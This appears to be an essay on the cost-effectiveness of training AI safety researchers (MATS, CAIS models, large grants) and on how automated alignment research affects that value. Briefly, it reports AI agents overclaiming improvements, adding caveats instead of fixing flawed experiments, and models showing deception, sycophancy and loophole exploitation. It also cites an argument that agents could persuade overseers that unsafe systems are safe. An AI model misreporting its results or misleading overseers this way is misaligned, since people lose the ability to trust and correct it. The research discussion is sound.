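Fellows also produce research during their training. Kidd counted more than 120 papers from 446 alumni, or roughly one for every four people. If papers were the only benefit, each would have cost about $150,000, based on the cost of an additional fellow. In an earlier survey, 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without MATS, but that figure doesn't show how many said only "possibly".

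The most important effect may be that a programme's graduates displace equally good applicants from the same jobs. To measure this, the audit suggests asking hiring managers who the other finalists were and what the employer would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. Even when the programme adds no researchers, it may still have saved the employer some searching, which has some value.

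The table adds these terms one at a time, starting from a baseline of 50%. Only the starting figures come from MATS.

| Assumption added | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|
| Half of fellows would have entered anyway | $136,000 |
| Each fellow uses $6,000 of a mentor's time | $156,000 |
| Each fellow does research worth $15,000 during training | $106,000 |
| Half of the added researchers displace someone equally good | $212,000 |
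| Those who remain do 80% as much as a typical colleague | $265,000 |

The last figure comes to $53,000 per research year if these researchers stay in the field for five years on average, and $132,500 if they stay for two. A programme that costs more may therefore be better value if its researchers stay longer, but a comparison of applicants that ends after eighteen months would not show whether they do.

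Kidd's main defence of MATS is that it speeds people up, which the formula also ignores. Suppose 70 out of 100 fellows would have entered the field anyway, but each starts six months sooner because of MATS. That adds 35 research years. The ten who enter only because of MATS add another 50 if they each stay for five years. Counting both groups lowers the cost per research year from $81,600 to $48,000. Six months for everyone is generous, since only 10% of surveyed alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said one to six months.

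### Fellows who go into capabilities research

A trained researcher can also join a capabilities team. One contributor to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a discussion of MATS's admissions, argued that incentives encourage this. Industry jobs in machine learning are among the best paid and most prestigious in the world, so a programme that prepares people for similar work will attract applicants who want those jobs. More applications and higher test scores would then be no evidence that fellows care more about safety.

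A reply from MATS compared the programme with SPAR, which accepts about three times as many people. The writer was willing to bet that SPAR's participants have much less research impact on average. That is probably true, but a highly selective programme can produce better researchers and still lose more of them to companies.

Only one of 72 alumni in utilistrutil's evaluation of the first four MATS cohorts described their work as capabilities research. The 2025 alumni survey can't update this figure, because its numbers for jobs at frontier companies seem to contain an error. People who have moved to capabilities teams may be less willing to answer a survey from a safety programme, so the true share is probably higher. Movement also goes the other way, as one fellow in summer 2023 would otherwise have been supporting capabilities research.

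When someone goes into capabilities work instead, the main harm is that the field has one fewer safety researcher, which p₁ already accounts for. As with researchers who switch in the other direction, one person probably has little effect on the pace of capabilities work, unless that person is exceptional or brings an important idea along. Job titles also don't reliably show whether someone's work helps safety. As Kidd acknowledged, people in the field still disagree about whether training models on human ratings helped safety or harmed it.

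### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published models that tried to include most of these terms. The models measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is 2,000 hours of work done now, at peak productivity, by a research scientist of average ability for machine learning, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The models counted a professor's year as ten of a research scientist's, and an engineer's or PhD student's as a tenth of one. They treated work on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, as ten times as relevant as work on adversarial robustness.

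*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* compared four programmes with simply paying someone to study trojans.

| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
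| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

One scientist could add 84 research years in a single year because the model assumed ten times the average ability and ten times the relevance, which multiply to 100 before discounts. It assumed roughly average ability for the students in the programmes. If the scientist also had average ability, the result would fall from 170 research years per $1 million to 17, slightly below ML Safety Scholars. Whether hiring a scientist is more cost-effective than training students therefore depends mostly on how good a scientist the funder can find.

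The model also discounted research by 20% for each year of delay, on the theory that early work in a young field attracts more people to it. Research done eight years from now is worth 17% of the same research today. This discount, lower productivity early in a career, and the chance of leaving AI together cut the estimate for ML Safety Scholars from about 1,000 research years per $1 million to 19, and the estimate for Atlas, which took secondary-school students, from 340 to 4.7.

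The Center for AI Safety also modelled events for established researchers. It estimated that a $5,200 social gathering at a machine-learning conference would produce 29,000 research years per $1 million, more than 80 times the figure for the best student programme. It assumed that one evening would shift many people's research very slightly towards safety for years afterwards, which would be almost impossible to check.

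The modellers described their inputs as first guesses and hadn't discussed the figures for Atlas with its main organisers. They did, however, give a low score to the Center's own course, ML Safety Scholars. The models are now most useful for finding the assumptions that matter, because their rankings are three years old and describe programmes that have closed or changed.

A comment on Arb Research's assessment applied the same 20% discount to AI Safety Camp and estimated about 75 research years per $1 million, assuming ten-year careers and counting only half of the recruits. The estimate halves if new researchers take three years to get started. The same method gives MATS about 33, 17 or 5.5 research years per $1 million at the three baselines. For MATS to match the camp's 75, its additional researchers would have to be 2 to 14 times as productive as the camp's. That is possible given how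 strictly MATS selects its fellows, but nobody has tested it.

### Hiring established researchers instead

A funder can also skip training and pay for researchers who are already experts. Coefficient Giving made its largest AI safety grant this way in 2026, to Resolution, a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* splits the total into $108 million outright and $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. A small part of the money will go to researchers elsewhere. Resolution wants world-class researchers to work in close teams on alignment theory and rigorous experiments, with AI systems doing some of the reasoning. It will pay well above the norm for universities and charities, but won't match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff.

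The same $160 million would pay for about 3,900 additional MATS places. At the three baselines, these would add roughly 2,350, 1,180 or 390 researchers if the field had enough mentors to train them and enough jobs afterwards, but it currently has too few of both. The researchers' salaries would be an additional cost.

Resolution's announcement doesn't include a headcount or a grant period, so any comparison needs invented numbers. If a newly trained researcher costs $300,000 a year in pay and computing and stays for five years, adding the cost of training brings the total to about $314,000, $327,000 or $382,000 per research year at the three baselines. The unknown baseline matters much less here because most of the money is spent on employing people.

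Suppose also that each of Resolution's researchers costs $1 million a year. If all of them come from outside alignment, each has to do about three times as much as a MATS recruit to be worth the money. But if 70% of them would otherwise have done alignment work elsewhere, each additional research year costs about $3.3 million, or ten times as much as one from a MATS recruit. This somewhat overstates the disadvantage, since people who move from a small charity may achieve more with better colleagues and more computing power.

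Even a tenfold difference in value is believable if a few exceptional people do most of the important work. Established researchers can also start immediately and supervise others, and employers say they lack people who can do this. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes more promising projects than people to work on them. The funder was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. With so much money and so few senior people, large grants may mostly move those people between safety organisations at higher pay.

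Coefficient Giving has also given the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, $10 million towards an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Recruiting people from outside the field doesn't leave vacancies in it. But when a small safety organisation loses a senior researcher to Resolution, a new MATS graduate probably can't replace them.

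## How long training takes and what AI automation does to its value

A new MATS graduate might need years of experience to replace a senior researcher who leaves for Resolution. In that time, AI systems may take over much of what the graduate learned to do. AI companies are already experimenting with automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the research under human direction. The longer a proposal takes to produce its first researcher, the more its value depends on how quickly these systems improve.

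### From a decision to the first research

Even a twelve-week fellowship takes about seven months from the application deadline to the end of the programme. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 cohort on 6 September 2026, and cleverhack lists 19 January 2027 as the start date. That 19-week wait is longer than the programme itself, so MATS could save more time by choosing fellows faster than by teaching them faster. A funder who decided in January 2027 to pay for more places could reasonably expect the first extra fellows to finish by the start of 2028.

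A university department needs about a year to find a supervisor and a student, and the doctorate takes around five more. The University of Austin needed about three years to admit its first undergraduates, so ten years is a fair guess for a new university's first doctoral graduates. If a school took two years to set up and began a specialised education at age six, it would produce its first 22-year-old researchers after 18 years. A child born from an embryo that parents chose in 2027 would be 25 in about 2053.

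The value of waiting that long depends on when AI can do most alignment research, and forecasts of related events differ by more than twenty years. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus gave a forecast of October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported median forecasts for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction), assuming it arrives before 2100.

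The forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. The institute asked about AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much higher bar than OpenAI's. OpenAI's date is also a target set by a company that benefits from optimism, while the institute has acknowledged that its median expert is probably underestimating progress. None of the three forecasts is specifically about alignment research.

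The table uses an early, a middle and a late date for AI automation. It assumes a decision at the start of 2027 and shows how many years a person from the first intake could work before AI automates the work. The delays are estimates.

| Proposal | Delay | First researchers | AI takes over at end of 2028 | End of 2035 | End of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 1 year | 2028 | 1 year | 8 years | 23 years |
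| Doctorate at an existing university | 6 years | 2033 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| New university | 10 years | 2037 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Education from age six | 18 years | 2045 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Genetic enhancement | 26 years | 2053 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences are larger for whole programmes, because a shorter programme also graduates more cohorts in the same period. If each programme added 100 researchers a year and they all stayed in the field, fellowships would produce 3,600 years of research by the end of 2035, and doctorates would produce 600.

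The table slightly understates the value of doctorates, since students do research before they graduate. A doctoral graduate may also be a better researcher than someone fresh from a fellowship. To make up for the late start, the doctoral graduate has to achieve about 2.7 times as much each year if AI takes over the research at the end of 2035, or 1.3 times as much if that happens at the end of 2050.

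### Two arguments about training juniors

Some people conclude that the field should stop training junior researchers. Their argument has four steps:

1. Junior researchers mostly do well-specified work, such as writing code, running experiments and improving a method against a known test.
2. AI systems can already do this work more cheaply, or will be able to before a trainee has repaid the cost of training.
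3. Trainees won't learn the harder parts of research before AI systems learn them too.
4. The money would therefore achieve more if it paid for AI systems and the computers they run on.

People who want more training can accept that AI will do the routine work and still reach the opposite conclusion:

1. When experiments become cheap, researchers are held back mainly by choosing which ones to run and working out whether the results are right.
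2. AI systems don't yet do either of these things reliably.
3. A person who can do both can direct many AI systems and so achieve far more than before.
4. Training can produce such people while they are still needed.

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, 20 for choosing the question and interpreting the results and 80 for the experiments. If AI does the experiments perfectly, she can finish five projects in the time one used to take. If only one in four of the AI's results is real and each takes her five hours to check, she spends 20 hours checking for every real result, on top of the original 20, and finishes only two and a half projects in that time. In either case, a junior who can only run experiments adds very little.

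The disagreement is therefore about judgement, and whether AI systems or human trainees will acquire enough of it first.

### Where AI already does well

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August 2026, is the most direct test of the claim about routine work. In it, AI agents tried to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 started from a survey of earlier work. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the model, and the agents could see one another's scores. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours and usually tried more than 150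 methods.

A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, raising a model from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 would close half of the gap. The best method for each fault closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a goal). For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

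Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal for all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, not counting the computers that trained the models. One researcher's proposal cost up to $1,200, at $150 an hour.

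The comparison favours the agents, however, because the human researchers couldn't see how their methods performed and try again. The best of 150 noisy scores will also be partly luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and the abstract of a later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, calls the human methods "one-shot". Anthropic is less careful in its own summary, where it reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap for deception and human researchers 20%. The 20% appears to be the average for the human proposals, and the best one closed about half of the gap. A fairer test would give people the same 48 hours and the same feedback.

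Chen and colleagues found some evidence against the view that human guidance will become more valuable. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. But people had chosen the faults and the tests, and when the agents had only one test to optimise, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests. In this study, what people decided to measure mattered far more than which method they suggested first.

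Another reason for caution comes from an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work out how a weak model could train a stronger one. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents recovered 97% of the stronger model's potential, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The winning method made no significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models.

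The August study had more success, but it let an agent work directly on an early version of a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of transferring a method from a small model. The agent closed 65% of the gap, and the version Anthropic released closed 72%. The agent had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced those figures, so they don't show that its version was almost as safe as the released one.

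Wen and colleagues justified their study by saying that alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them, which is also the usual argument for training more people. For problems whose solutions can be clearly scored, automation now looks cheaper than training researchers, so a school that mainly taught students to improve such scores would be a poor investment.

### Where AI does badly

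The results were very different when AI agents had to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished conference papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and access to powerful computers. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

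They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents again ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the model used in Anthropic's August study, so the difference in results is probably due more to the task than to the model. A repeat of one project with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

The agents did all the engineering without help. Most of the people Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. Agents have improved considerably since 2025, when they scored 30–40% on the work trial that Schons and colleagues gave to consultancies, and newer models have appeared since both studies.

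Both agents began with reasonable ideas but tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave them up too early. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. They spent less than half of their budget for AI models. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the experiment. The reviewers had found many of the faults that human experts later identified, but had listed them among minor complaints. The agents gave all the criticisms similar weight, although a large part of research taste is knowing which ones should make you start again.

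Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues have released the reviews so that others can judge them, and the faults are basic enough that bias seems unlikely to explain both rejections. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents handle evidence, similarly reports that only 16–29% of the improvements agents claim are real.

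### Why checking may be the hardest part

Better models could correct many of these faults within a year or two, but another problem could remain. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that AI agents could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

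Some research tasks have answers that experts can check, such as a proof or a piece of code. Others have no clear standard, and human judgement about them is systematically wrong. Alignment has many tasks of the second kind because nobody can safely release a powerful system to see whether it causes a disaster. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply to the real system.

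Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch than human mistakes. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents can also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, and they produce more work than anyone can read carefully.

Their errors are also likely to be related. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%. Copies of the same model will often share assumptions, so many favourable papers may provide little more evidence of safety than one.

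This supports the view that people who can check research will become more valuable, but it also makes training them look less promising. If experienced researchers misjudge these questions, they can't reliably teach newcomers to judge them well, and neither group gets much feedback when it is wrong. Researchers have usually developed judgement by running experiments and seeing most of them fail. If AI takes over that work, employers may also have less reason to hire the juniors who would have become senior researchers.

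In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) expects companies to automate experiments anyway, because the skills are nearly the same as those for capabilities research. That makes it more urgent to decide what the experiments should measure. He counts both designing tests and developing theory about what alignment means as conceptual work, which he thinks AI will be slower to take over because there is no clear signal of progress. If he is right, training in theory and evaluation design will keep its value longer than training in running experiments.

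Many safety researchers expect companies to hand over even this work eventually. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, hopes to build a model that people trust to do alignment research more than they trust themselves. Somebody still has to decide when a model deserves that trust. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role late in automation to that of a funding body that evaluates the research it pays for. That role would probably need far fewer people than a national school would train, but they would have to be very good.

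### How programmes are changing

Training programmes have started looking for people with more experience or different skills. For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS added a track for founders and field-builders and another for biosecurity. It also invited technical researchers with no machine-learning experience to apply if they could show strong reasoning. Its newer Residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year to highly independent researchers pursuing their own agendas. Anthropic has opened a residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. Another new fellowship, M3, is for senior security professionals.

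These changes fit a world in which AI does the routine work, but they would also make sense without AI. Employers were already short of managers and independent researchers, so programmes would have reason to recruit people for those roles anyway.

Fellowship budgets may be the clearest sign that training programs are adapting to automation. MATS gave each autumn fellow $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 for computing. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid for an agent, $8,000 would buy 2,000 hours of AI work, about twelve times the hours a person works in a full-time month. In practice, much of the money will pay for training models instead. Even so, a fellow now has to decide how to use resources that only a small research team would once have had. At least a few newcomers can do this, since Chen and Wen both did some of their work on automated researchers through Anthropic's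 fellowship.

What students practise has changed less, at least in the published descriptions. Most of ARENA's course, for example, still consists of coding exercises with known answers. Those exercises remain useful, because someone who has never trained a model will struggle to notice when an AI system has trained one badly. But they could take up less of the course, leaving more time to practise checking AI systems' work.

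Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that would make a good training exercise. One team prompts an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team tries to find them with the help of AI. Most judgements in alignment have no known answer, but here the errors are known, so students would learn within a day what they had missed. Students could also review the one agent-written paper that Kirgis and colleagues have released, then check whether the expert's review identifies the same fatal faults. A programme that also used such exercises for admission would soon find out whether its training improves people or whether some are better at checking from the start.

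### If AI development slows down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on a slower pace. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Anthropic repeated its support in an assessment of security incidents that its own models had caused. It admitted that its pre-release checks hadn't warned it of such severe misalignment, and wrote that alignment and security have to mature faster than capabilities advance.

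If an agreement delayed the middle date in the table from the end of 2035 to the end of 2040, a fellow would have 13 productive years instead of 8, a doctoral graduate 8 instead of 3, and a new university's first graduate 4 instead of none. Fellowships would still give the most years per person because fellows start work soonest. But if a doctoral graduate did twice as much useful work each year as a former fellow, the delay would make the doctorate the better option. It would be worth 16 years of a former fellow's work, against 13 for the fellowship, whereas without the delay it would be worth 6 against 8. A funder who expects a long slowdown should therefore move money towards doctorates and consider new professorships.

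Five more years would not be enough for the slowest proposals. Education from age six would produce its first researchers in 2045, ten years after the middle date, and genetic enhancement would produce its first eighteen years after that date. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares recommend enhancement only together with a halt to the race to superintelligence. Slower progress of the kind Amodei describes would have to last for decades to give their plan enough time.

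The effect of a slowdown depends on what it restricts as well as how long it lasts. If companies delayed new models but kept using existing ones for alignment, people who can direct and check AI work would have more time to use those models. If safety rules also restricted autonomous agents, people would again do more of the experiments themselves, and ordinary engineering skills would regain some of their value.

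Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to this and that Altman had promised to match it. These evaluators would have to start within months, long before a new doctoral student could graduate. A slowdown could therefore make long training more worthwhile while also creating an immediate need for short courses that teach experienced engineers and scientists to evaluate AI systems.
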